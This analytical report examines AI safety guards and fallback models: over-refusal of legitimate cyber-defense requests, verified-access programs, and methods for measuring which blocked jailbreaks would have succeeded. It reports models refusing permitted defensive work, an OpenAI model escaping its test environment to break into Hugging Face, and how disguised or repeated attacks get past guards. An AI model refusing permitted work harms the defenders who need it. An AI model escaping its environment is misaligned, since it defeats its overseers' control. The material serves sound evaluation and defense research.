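On the science questions in Vals AI's tests, Fable 5 ranked second with fallback on and 94th with refusals counted as failures. The whole difference comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so users with fallback turned on lost very little on exam questions like these.

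The effect of switching to a fallback model is less clear on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended work by AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself. When the safeguards diverted some or all of a task to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. This gap doesn't measure the effect of the fallback, because the diverted tasks were different and may have been harder. The published figures are also not quite consistent. The evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks, but the combined score of 22.0% implies that only about 15% were diverted.

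The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, didn't run its verified tests. It objected to Anthropic's requirement that prompts be kept for 30 days, because this would have exposed its private questions.

### How OpenAI reroutes requests

OpenAI began rerouting suspicious cybersecurity requests four months before Fable 5 came out. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. Classifiers sent its high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, and OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of requests.

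At first, the checks could restrict a customer's whole account. The customer could then regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining a verification program, but OpenAI accepted that this wouldn't suit everyone and planned to check individual requests in most cases. If the classifier wrongly flags one of a developer's 1,000 requests, restricting the account can weaken hundreds of answers instead of just one.

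In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan (2026) found dozens of false positives reported in Codex's public code repository and warned that repeated flags could still cause every request from an account to be rerouted. The reports confirm that such errors happen, but calculating a false-positive rate would also require the number of requests that went through normally.

OpenAI's safeguards had more layers by September, when it released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A mistaken flag on an account can therefore make the main model itself more cautious. OpenAI also says Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and handles unsafe ones better, but it expected the safeguards as a whole to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants.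 Both can be true because the model may refuse less often while the monitors around it block more.

Only a small group of testers got Astra's full cybersecurity capabilities at first. Fortune (2026) reports that this group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's verified-access program. OpenAI planned to admit more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the model's calibration.

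### Why telling the model isn't enough

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when defenders try to avoid a wrongful block by explaining that their work is legitimate. It uses 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. The researchers, from the AI data company Scale AI, tested three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

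The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. The models refused some of the most important work at a much higher rate.

| Defensive task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
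| Log analysis | 0% |

These are refusals by the main models, so they reflect over-caution in general, not just the effect of filters. Campbell and colleagues also defined refusal broadly, counting vague, generic advice as well as outright denials, and used automated pattern matching to find both. When Campbell (2026) summarizes the study in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, he describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, which doesn't match the paper.

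The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. But these rates and the total imply that only about 120 prompts contained such words and that they accounted for roughly 37 of the 291 refusals, so most refusals must have had other causes. Campbell and colleagues could also predict refusals much better from a numerical summary of a prompt's meaning than from its keywords. The models seem to refuse defensive requests because they are close in meaning to attacks, and careful wording won't change that similarity.

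Prompts that claimed authorization, such as "I'm on the blue team", were refused more often than those that didn't (21.8% compared with 11.6%). The rate rose to 50% when the prompt also contained an attack-related word, but that figure rests on only an estimated ten prompts. When the researchers removed the claims from the refused prompts and tried again, the refusal rate for all prompts that had originally included a claim fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of this drop could be chance, since a model may answer on a second attempt even if the wording hasn't changed.

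Such claims unsurprisingly don't help, because an attacker can type them too. The problem is worse for automated defenders, which may be unable to reword a request. If an agent had to analyze malware and then harden a system, and the refusals in the table were independent, it would avoid refusal at both steps only about 37% of the time. Current models may do much better or worse.

### What verified access fixes

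Verified access gives the operator information about the sender that isn't in the prompt. Suppose a request has a 1% chance of being harmful when it comes from the general public. If verification keeps out 95% of attackers and half of legitimate users, the chance among verified users falls to about 0.1%. An operator that blocks requests with more than a 0.5% chance of being harmful should then block this one from the public and allow it from verified users. The block still does its full harm to legitimate users who didn't get through verification.

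OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes an early program of this kind, which started alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI offered verified defenders more precise safeguards and let a smaller group use a specialized model for authorized offensive testing. Approval covers only internal work, and some safeguards remain.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. They cover Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

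| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organizations | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

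An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations applying for Defense Access must use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days. The rules become stricter on December 15, 2026. Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of the team's security work. These requirements are a burden, but a stolen verified account would be more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one.

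Anthropic normally retains data from everyone in the program to monitor for misuse. Organizations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal use. Companies that want to let their own customers prompt the model can't yet get approval. Even approved users may run into blocks on work their tier allows.

Biologists have a separate route, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards.

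### Leaving for models without filters

Verification suits a security team that does this work every day much better than someone who does it for one afternoon. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to his own project. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He objected to handing over his ID, waiting for approval and giving up control of his data just to protect his own product. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). It confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the fix.

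His post appeared on November 19 and drew more than 500 points on the technology forum Hacker News (Cornelißen, 2026, *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*). Cornelißen notes that the post describes one person's experience and that the engineer doesn't name the Claude model he used. Anthropic's usage policy expressly permits security research on systems that the user owns, but a filter can't determine who owns them. Anthropic also says that users don't need verification to review code or patch known issues, so at least part of this block looks like an error. The engineer also wanted to adapt published attack code to test his own services, and Anthropic deliberately restricts that kind of work.

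In a higher-stakes example from Bianco, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Hugging Face's main cloud model refused to help with the forensic investigation, and switching to the open-weight GLM-5.2 delayed the company's response. Bianco thinks most organizations lack the expertise to switch so quickly, and he recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse and keep a replacement ready. He says the model itself refused, so a filter may not have been involved.

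He also argues that attackers face no such penalty, because they can choose an open model that doesn't refuse them. How much this matters depends on how good those models are, and Bianco says they have closed most of the gap with the leading models. If so, filters on the leading models prevent little, but a defender with a replacement ready also loses little by switching. If the leading models are still well ahead, the filters restrict attackers and unverified defenders to weaker tools. Either way, the defenders worst off are those with neither verified access nor a second model ready when an attack begins.

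## Telling which blocked attacks would have failed

Whether a guard is worth using despite its wrongful blocks depends partly on how many attacks it prevents. Operators can't learn that number by counting blocks, because the count includes both preventive blocks, which stop attacks that would have succeeded, and redundant blocks, which stop attacks that would have failed anyway. To tell them apart, an operator has to decide what counts as failure and then find out what the main model would have done with each blocked prompt.

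### Three ways an attack can fail

In the simplest case, an attack fails because the main model refuses. It also fails if the model answers but the answer is useless, perhaps because it is wrong or too vague to follow. Even an accurate, detailed answer counts as a failure if the attacker could have got the same thing from free tools or a quick search.

Refusals are the easiest outcome to count, but a refusal doesn't always mean the attack failed. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) graded each answer once for refusal and once for harm. In one of their tests, a guard let through 72 of 100 attacks. The main model refused 34 of those, but 13 of the refusals also contained harmful help, because the model declined and then partly complied. Of the 38 answers that weren't refusals, 35 gave harmful help and three didn't. Counting every refusal as a failed attack would have missed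 13 of the 48 successful attacks.

Researchers usually use a language model to judge whether an answer is useful to an attacker. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 10 based on its clarity, accuracy and detail. Such grades depend heavily on which model gives them. When Zhang and colleagues had four models grade the same answers, the attack success rates differed by a factor of two to four. Some models counted an answer as a success if it laid out the structure of an attack but left out the harmful content, while others did not.

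Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested how reliable their own grader was. When it graded the same answer twice, its verdict changed 4.7% of the time. It also refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second grader judged 167 of those harmful. Treating the refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rates by 7 to 9 percentage points. One of the researchers read 618 answers, most of which were difficult for the grader, and judged 494 harmful. The grader had marked only 342 of those as harmful. An operator who relied on it would therefore overestimate how many blocked attacks would have failed.

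To judge whether a useful answer gives an attacker anything new, someone has to compare it with what the attacker could already do. Anthropic's draft severity scale builds in that comparison, which is why a cybersecurity jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating. The scale has four axes:

- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- breadth, or how many kinds of attack it works for
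- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain it

The sum of the scores sets a level from 0 ("informational") to 4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think it understates the risk, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak scores lower on capability gain if only some of its outputs work and the attacker needs expert knowledge to tell which ones.

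An operator could apply the capability-gain test to the answer each blocked prompt would have produced, and count the attack as a failure if the gain is zero. This would probably work better for cybersecurity than for biological weapons. The draft's criterion is whether an answer helps experts as well as novices, but weapons classifiers are meant largely to stop novices, who can gain from information experts already have. The scale also rates jailbreak techniques rather than single prompts.

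None of the three guard studies applies this test. They check only whether the answer was harmful, so their success rates include answers that an attacker could have found elsewhere.

### Running the same prompts without the guard

To find out which blocks prevented a harmful answer, the operator can run each harmful prompt through the main model with the guard off, grade the answer and compare the grade with the guard's verdict. There are four possible results.

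| | Succeeds with no guard | Fails with no guard |
|---|---|---|
| Guard blocks it | Preventive block | Redundant block |
| Guard lets it through | Successful attack | Failed attack |

The unguarded success rate is the share of all these prompts in the left column. Recall on successful attacks is the share of the left column that the guard blocks. The preventive share, calculated from the top row, is the fraction of blocks that prevented a successful attack.

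The test is fairly easy for an input filter, because the filter's decision doesn't depend on the main model's answer. The operator can run the filter and the model separately on the same prompts and match up the results. For live traffic, the operator could replay a sample of blocked prompts in a closed environment where the answers go only to a grader.

A main model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one unguarded run may not show whether a blocked attack would have failed. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts with the model set to pick the most likely token at every step, which should have made its answers repeatable, but 6.3% of the answers still changed. If a blocked prompt succeeds in one of five unguarded runs, it is reasonable to count it as a fifth of a preventive block.

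The operator also has to count the guard's blocks separately from the main model's refusals. Zhang and colleagues could do this easily because the guard always returned the same message, so any answer that matched it exactly was a block. In one comparison, a service with one guard turned away 100 of 100 harmful requests, and a service with a different guard turned away 91. The totals were similar, but the first guard had blocked 99 requests and the second had blocked none. The requests arrived in a form the second guard couldn't read, and the main model had refused all 91.

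To find out whether a blocked request would have succeeded, evaluators have to run it without the classifier. Even a correct count of blocks shows only which component stopped each request.

### The same guard in front of different models

Zhang and colleagues put the same guards in front of three small open-weight models (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and Pixtral). Each test used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The table gives the results for plainly worded requests with WildGuard and Llama Guard 3.

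| Main model | Successes with no guard | WildGuard blocks | Successes with WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 blocks | Successes with Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 3 | 100 | 0 | 81 | 2 |
| InternVL3 | 5 | 100 | 0 | 81 | 5 |
| Pixtral | 45 | 100 | 0 | 81 | 9 |

WildGuard had perfect recall on all three models, but 97 of its 100 blocks were redundant with Qwen3-VL, compared with 55 with Pixtral.

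WildGuard also flagged 78 of 100 harmless prompts chosen to be difficult and 13 of 100 that the researchers treated as ordinary. If a service received ten ordinary harmless prompts for every attack, a far higher share of attacks than most services would see, WildGuard would wrongly flag about 130 harmless prompts for every 100 attacks. It would make about 43 wrongful flags per attack prevented with Qwen3-VL, but only about three with Pixtral.

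#### Disguised attacks

The researchers then disguised the requests in two ways, and WildGuard's recall fell from 100% to less than a third. They ran the whole experiment twice. In the table, the estimated preventive share is the drop in successful attacks divided by the number of blocks.

| Main model | Disguise | Blocks per 100 | Successes without and with the guard | Drop | Preventive share | Preventive share, repeat run |
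|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | A | 28 | 57, 48 | 9 | 32% | 57% |
| InternVL3 | B | 30 | 39, 25 | 14 | 47% | 60% |
| Pixtral | A | 28 | 60, 44 | 16 | 57% | 50% |
| Pixtral | B | 30 | 51, 31 | 20 | 67% | 97% |

In the first run, roughly a third to two-thirds of the blocks were preventive. These estimates are imprecise because they compare separate runs with and without the guard, and the model's answers can change between runs. The drop of nine in the first row isn't statistically significant, and the last row's share rose from 67% to 97% when the run was repeated. Still, all the estimates are far above the 5% for plain requests to InternVL3.

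WildGuard had lower recall on disguised requests to InternVL3 than on plain ones, but it prevented more successful attacks. It blocked all 100 plain requests, which prevented five successes, and only 28 or 30 of the disguised requests, which prevented about 9 or 14. The disguises had made InternVL3 much more likely to help, so a larger share of the blocked requests would have succeeded.

#### A guard that did most of the work

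In another test, the requests sent to Pixtral were outside the text, which is all that WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 can read. With no guard, 60 of 100 requests succeeded. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 blocked none, and the success rate stayed at about 60%. GuardReasoner-VL, which also reads images, blocked 98 requests and cut the number of successes to two, so about 58 of its blocks stopped attacks that would have succeeded. With Qwen3-VL as the main model, the same guard blocked 99 requests, but only six would have succeeded.

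GuardReasoner-VL also flagged 81 of 100 difficult harmless prompts and 11 of 100 ordinary ones in this format. An operator using Pixtral might accept these false positives, since the guard stops nearly all of the many attacks that would otherwise succeed. The same false-positive rates would be much harder to justify for Qwen3-VL.

#### What the 0%, 45% and 99% mean

The percentages in the study's title are WildGuard's share of all the requests the guarded service turned away. The share was zero when WildGuard couldn't read the request and 41% to 45% when it read a disguised attack as sent. The 99% comes from tests that gave WildGuard the original request behind the disguise, which a deployed guard never receives.

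That last setup overstated the guard's benefit, showing 38 to 59 fewer successful attacks per 100, compared with 9 to 20 fewer when the guard classified the text the attacker had sent. Zhang and colleagues found that some test software makes it easy to give the guard the wrong text by accident, but they found no other published result that was inflated this way. Anyone using a published test to estimate preventive blocks should check which version of the prompt the guard classified.

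### Why ordinary recall misleads

Suppose 5 of 100 attacks would succeed with no guard, and a guard blocks 95 of the 100, so its recall is 95%. The five attacks it misses could be the five that would succeed, in which case every attack it blocked would have failed anyway, or they could all be attacks that would have failed, in which case it blocked all five that would have succeeded. A guard with 95% recall on all attacks can therefore have anywhere from 0% to 100% recall on the attacks that would succeed.

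More generally, if *r* is ordinary recall and *s* is the unguarded success rate, recall on successful attacks is at least

max(0, (r + s − 1)/s)

and at most

min(1, r/s).

When s is small, these limits are usually too far apart to be useful.

Llama Guard 3's results on InternVL3 are close to the worst case. It blocked 81 of 100 plain requests, but five attacks succeeded with the guard and five without it. Prompts that pass the guard reach the main model unchanged, so these were probably the same five. If the guard's misses were unrelated to which attacks would succeed, the chance that all five would be among its 19 misses would be about 1 in 6,500.

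One likely explanation is that some requests look mild to both the guard and the main model. Some may really be mild, in which case the grader was too strict and little harm got through. On Pixtral, by contrast, the same guard cut successful attacks from 45 to 9, an 80% reduction that is close to its ordinary recall of 81%.

#### Filters tested with whole services

Xin and colleagues tested six filters with seven main models, using 417 harmful requests and ten attack methods. They concluded that nearly every method could be detected by at least one filter, and that earlier studies may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. But their main detection rates cover all attacks, including those the main model would have refused. The table shows how this affects the results for Llama Guard as an input filter in four of their tests, each with a different combination of model and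 attack method. The last column comes from applying the limits above.

| Main model | Succeed with no guard | Flagged by the input filter | Possible recall on successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 88% | No successes to catch |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6% | 88% | 0% to 100% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 39% | 14% to 55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99% | 100% | About 100% |

Every attack blocked in the first row would have failed anyway, while nearly every attack blocked in the last row would have succeeded. The detection rate in the second row is as high as in the first, but the filter could have stopped all of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, or none of them.

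Xin and colleagues also charted detection rates separately for successful attacks on one model, Mistral 7B, which is the more useful comparison. The two Llama models they tested resisted most of the attacks, and Xin and colleagues argue that the few successful ones tended to be harder to detect. If this holds generally, a guard will catch a smaller share of successful attacks as the main model gets better at refusing. Their evidence is fairly weak, however, because the rate at which attacks got past the filters includes attacks that then failed against the model.

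High recall on successful attacks isn't enough to show that a guard is good, either. In the same study, Prompt Guard flagged nearly all attacks from most attack methods, but it also flagged every harmless prompt.

### When safeguards stop the same attacks

The main model's refusals and the guard's blocks are two safeguards against the same attack. For two safeguards that judge the same prompt, Alotaibi and Ahmed write the share of attacks that get past both as

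m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)),

where m₁ and m₂ are the shares that each one misses alone and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the main model and the guard each miss 5% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 0.25% of attacks get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, ρ is 1 and 5% get through, so the guard adds nothing.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards, including an 8-billion-parameter guard model, on two chat models from 2023, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B. The models are old, but the results show how widely the preventive share can vary. On Vicuna, the guard model blocked 98 of 100 plain harmful prompts, though only about 7% of such prompts succeeded without it. It also blocked 786 of 800 prompts that an automated search had refined to get past the model or one of its safeguards. Of those 800 prompts, 73.5% succeeded without the guard model and 1.4%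 succeeded with it, so about 577 of the 786 blocks, or 73%, were preventive.

#### Two filters in front of Llama 2

For Llama 2, which refuses much more readily, the number of blocked attacks was a poor guide to which safeguard helped. A probe reading one of the model's middle layers blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but almost none of those would have succeeded. A simple filter that looks for unusual tokens blocked only 295, but many of those would have succeeded.

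The researchers compared success with and without each filter, prompt by prompt. The correlation was 0.965 for the probe and 0.520 for the token filter, where 1 means that the filter made no difference to which attacks succeeded. These correlations can be turned into rough counts. A filter that only blocks can remove successes but never add any, and in that case the square of the correlation equals

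[g/(1 − g)] / [s/(1 − s)],

where g is the success rate with the filter and s is the rate without it. If 160 of the 800 prompts would have succeeded unguarded, which is an assumption, the probe's 514 blocks prevented about 9 of those successes and the token filter's 295 blocks prevented about 110. An operator who chose between them by block count would keep the wrong one.

#### An attack that adapts to the guard

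A high preventive share against one attack doesn't guarantee a high share against another. When Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model to rewrite the prompts in attacks on Vicuna, 78% of attempts failed with no guard and 81% failed with it. The guarded attacks started from the prompts found in the unguarded run and then had extra rounds of rewriting, so the guard would presumably have stopped more on identical prompts.

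#### Adding more safeguards

With the guard alone, 3% of the search-refined attacks on Vicuna succeeded. With all seven safeguards, 2.3% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of harmless prompts that went unanswered rose from 26% with the guard alone to 83% with all seven safeguards. With no safeguards, Vicuna refused 8% of the harmless prompts.

Testing the safeguards one at a time wouldn't have shown how many harmless prompts go unanswered when all of them run together. In the separate tests, 60% of harmless prompts were stopped by at least one safeguard. With the safeguards combined, 83% went unanswered. The additional 23 points came from interactions, since some of the safeguards change the prompt or the way the model answers it.

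Without the guard model, the other six safeguards together also let through more attacks than their separate tests predicted, 57% rather than 47%. The best of the six let through 65% by itself, so adding the other five helped, but less than half as much as predicted.

Most of such overlap seems to come from some requests being easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard is in place. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly on unprotected Vicuna, the correlation between runs in terms of which requests succeeded was 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that level, so the data don't clearly support attributing the overlap to safeguards that work in similar ways.

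### What redundant blocks do to the cost calculation

In the earlier example of a million prompts a day, a guard with a false-positive rate of 0.05% wrongly flagged about five prompts for each of the 95 attacks it caught. If only 5 of those attacks would have succeeded without the guard, it wrongly flagged 100 prompts for each attack it prevented. At a false-positive rate of 0.38%, there are 40 wrongful flags per attack caught and about 760 per attack prevented.

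The general formula is

wrongful flags per attack prevented = f(1 − b) / (b · s · q),

where f is the false-positive rate, b the base rate, s the unguarded success rate and q the recall on successful attacks. Ordinary recall doesn't appear in it at all. Halving the unguarded success rate, for instance by training the main model to refuse more attacks, doubles the number of wrongful flags per prevented attack even if the guard stays the same.

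#### Adjusting the cost rule

The original cost rule flags a prompt when p, the probability that it is harmful, exceeds C/(C + L), where C is the cost of a wrongful block and L the loss from a missed harmful prompt. If only a share s of harmful prompts would succeed, and L now means the loss from a successful attack, the expected loss from allowing a prompt falls from p·L to p·s·L. The operator should then flag the prompt when

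p > C / (C + sL).

An operator whose estimate of L already allows for the main model's refusals should use the original rule, because adjusting for refusals again would discount the loss twice.

The next table applies the adjusted rule, assuming that a successful attack is 999 times as bad as a wrongful block. The three lower success rates come from Zhang and colleagues' measurements for plain requests.

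| Unguarded success rate | Flag if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 45% (Pixtral) | 0.22% |
| 5% (InternVL3) | 2.0% |
| 3% (Qwen3-VL) | 3.2% |

An operator using Qwen3-VL should therefore set the threshold about 30 times as high as one whose model answers every harmful request.

The share of missed attacks that succeed can greatly change how many harmless prompts a guard should block. In one case using the bell-curve guard from the earlier examples, 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful and a successful attack is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block. If every missed attack succeeds, the best threshold flags 6.7% of harmless prompts and catches 93% of attacks. If only 5% succeed, and success is unrelated to the guard's score, the best threshold flags 0.6% of harmless prompts and catches 69% of attacks.

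On a million prompts, the higher threshold avoids about 60,600 wrongful blocks and misses 24 more attacks. About 1.2 of those attacks would succeed, and they would do as much harm as 12,000 wrongful blocks, so raising the threshold is clearly worthwhile.

The adjustment also changes what a fixed budget implies. Before it, a false-positive budget of 0.1% for this guard implied that a missed attack was 85 times as bad as a wrongful block. If 1 missed attack in 20 succeeds, the same budget implies that a successful attack is 1,700 times as bad as a wrongful block. A budget that seems to undervalue attacks may therefore be more reasonable than it looks if the main model refuses most of them.

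#### Which success rate to use

The rule counts each prompt as a single attempt, though an attacker can try again. It also needs the success rate for harmful prompts that score near the threshold, because a small change in the threshold affects only those prompts. An average over all attacks could be far too low. Attackers try to make their prompts look harmless to the guard and get past the main model's refusals, so the attacks with the lowest scores may be the most likely to succeed.

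This would have been a serious error for an operator running InternVL3 behind WildGuard. Without WildGuard, plain requests succeeded 5% of the time, which gives a threshold of 2.0% if a successful attack is 999 times as bad as a wrongful block. But WildGuard blocked all of the plain requests. The attacks it missed were disguised, and attacks using one of the disguises succeeded 57% of the time without WildGuard. At that success rate, the threshold should be about 0.18%, one-eleventh as high.

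## Is blocking a failing attack a waste?

An operator that finds most of its blocks are redundant may wonder why it makes them. The argument for stopping has three premises:

1. The attack would have failed without the guard.
2. Blocking it achieves nothing else.
3. Being ready to block it costs harmless users something.

If all three are true, the block is a net loss.

The third premise holds even though stopping one attacker takes nothing away from anyone else. A guard that flags a failing attack also flags every harmless prompt with the same score, so an operator who lowers the threshold to catch more failing attacks also blocks more legitimate work. In the earlier comparison of two thresholds for the bell-curve guard, the lower one caught 24 more attacks in a million prompts and blocked about 60,600 more harmless prompts. If all 24 attacks would have failed, the users who sent those harmless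 prompts lost their answers without any successful attack being prevented.

Probably the best real example is the classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon reported a bypass of Fable 5. The classifier causes more false positives in coding. On the day it suspended the model, Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor software flaws that were already known. In Anthropic's later tests, the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws, so an attacker might get the same help from Opus 4.8 unless its own safeguards prevent that.

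### An attack that fails once may succeed later

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed the next time. An attack with an independent 5% chance of success per try has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries, by the formula used earlier for wrongful flags, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a guard catches 95% of the tries that would have succeeded. The chance of success per try falls to 0.25%, and the chance of at least one success in 20 tries falls from 64% to about 5%. The attacker would need about 410 tries to get back to 64%. If the guard catches none of the tries that would have succeeded, the chance in 20 tries stays at 64%, however many failing tries it blocks.

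These figures are for an attacker who rewords each try. A guard normally gives an unchanged prompt the same score every time, so it would stop either all 20 identical tries or none.

The operator has to choose one rule for all 20 tries, and that rule lowers the attacker's chance of success by 59 percentage points. Blocking only one try would lower it from 64% to 62%, so the benefit seems too small to justify a wrongful block if we consider each block separately.

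#### What repeated tests found

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2, a small model from 2023. Their language-model grader counted no successes when the model answered each request once, but at least one success for half of the requests when the model answered each unchanged request 100 times.

The true share may be lower, because repeated testing gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly marks 0.5% of useless answers as harmful, it will mark at least one in a set of 100 such answers about 39% of the time. Some of the 100 answers were also incoherent or unrelated to the request.

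*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) reports failure rates close to the 5% in the example. With 100 answers per prompt, the rate was 5.5% at the least random setting and 7.6% at the most random. Some of those failures may have given an attacker nothing useful, since the count includes answers that merely failed to refuse.

#### Why the average can mislead

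The formula also assumes that every request has the same chance of success, which is usually wrong. VentureBeat reports prompt-injection tests in which attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The gap between 63% and 99% suggests that some targets were much harder than others. When the model operated a computer instead, no attack succeeded even after 200 attempts.

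The next table shows three ways to get an average of 5% per try.

| Chance of success on each try | At least one success in 1 try | In 20 tries | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every request | 5% | 64% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% for half of requests, zero for the rest | 5% | 44% | 50% |
| 100% for 1 request in 20, zero for the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The first premise is true of 95% of the requests in the bottom row, because an attack there that fails once will always fail. It isn't reliably true of any request in the top row.

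Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate where a real attack falls between these extremes. They try each request up to 100 times, fit a curve to the spread of success rates, and use it to predict the result of many more tries. For large n, the share of requests that succeed at least once is about

1 − k·n^(−α),

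where k and α come from the fitted curve. A small α means that many requests have almost no chance of success, so extra tries help the attacker only slowly. From 100 tries per request, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries to within 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. Against one model, an attack method that did worse than another on the first try had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single tries can be wrong.

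#### Attackers and models change

An attacker can also learn from a failed attempt. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), by two researchers at Cisco, which sells security products, tested leading models with single messages and with longer conversations. The two tests ranked the models differently and exposed different weaknesses. An operator that has tested only single messages therefore can't assume that an attack that fails once will keep failing if the attacker persists.

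A low success rate can still mean many successes. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, but more weaknesses remained than the overall rates suggested.

The main model can also change, and a failure rate measured on one version or task may not hold for the next. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that, in its hacking experiments, GPT-5 refused 6% of runs, GPT-5.1 refused 33% and GPT-5.4 refused 56%. An open-weight Qwen model refused none of its 114 runs in one experiment but 78% of 421 in another.

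Removing the guard could also change how often attacks fail. Some attackers now work on getting past the guard, and if it stopped blocking a certain kind of attack, they could concentrate on the model's refusals instead.

### Some requests do fail every time

None of this shows that every attack will eventually succeed. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the other half of the requests failed in all 100 tries. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful requests through four small open-weight models, 20 times each. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of the requests got the same verdict every time, usually a refusal. Some of the rest only moved between a refusal and a partial answer.

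Whether an attack succeeds seems to depend heavily on what it requests. In a statistical model by Alotaibi and Ahmed, differences between requests accounted for about 69% of the variation in attack success. An operator could therefore test which requests its main model always refuses and stop using its false-positive budget on them.

It is hard to show that a request will always fail. If it fails in all of 100 tests, its true chance of success could still be about 3% per try, by the same 3/n rule that applies to false positives. At 3%, there is a 46% chance that at least one of 20 more tries would succeed. To show that this chance is below 1%, the operator would need about 6,000 tests with no successes.

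Even 6,000 failed attacks cover only the kinds of attack that people tried. Willison (2026), discussing that many failed prompt-injection attempts, acknowledged that training models to resist such attacks appears to make the attacks much harder to carry out. But he said the failures didn't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail, and he still wouldn't deploy a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

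### What a block adds to a log

The second premise is that blocking a failing attack achieves nothing else. Blocking one could have at least four benefits, but an operator can get most of them by logging the flag and letting the request through.

#### Evidence for account bans

A failed attack can reveal an attacker who is likely to try again. Suppose a guard flags 95% of an attacker's tries, whether or not they would succeed, and each try has a 5% chance of success without a guard. The table shows the attacker's chance of at least one success in up to 20 tries, assuming the operator can ban the account instantly and the attacker can't open another.

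| What the operator does | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|
| Logs flags but never acts on them | 64% |
| Logs flags and bans the account after the third | 15% |
| Blocks flagged requests | 5% |
| Blocks flagged requests and bans the account after the third | 0.8% |

Logging with quick bans removes 85% of the risk without blocking any requests. The remaining 15% comes mainly from the three flagged requests that the model answers before the ban.

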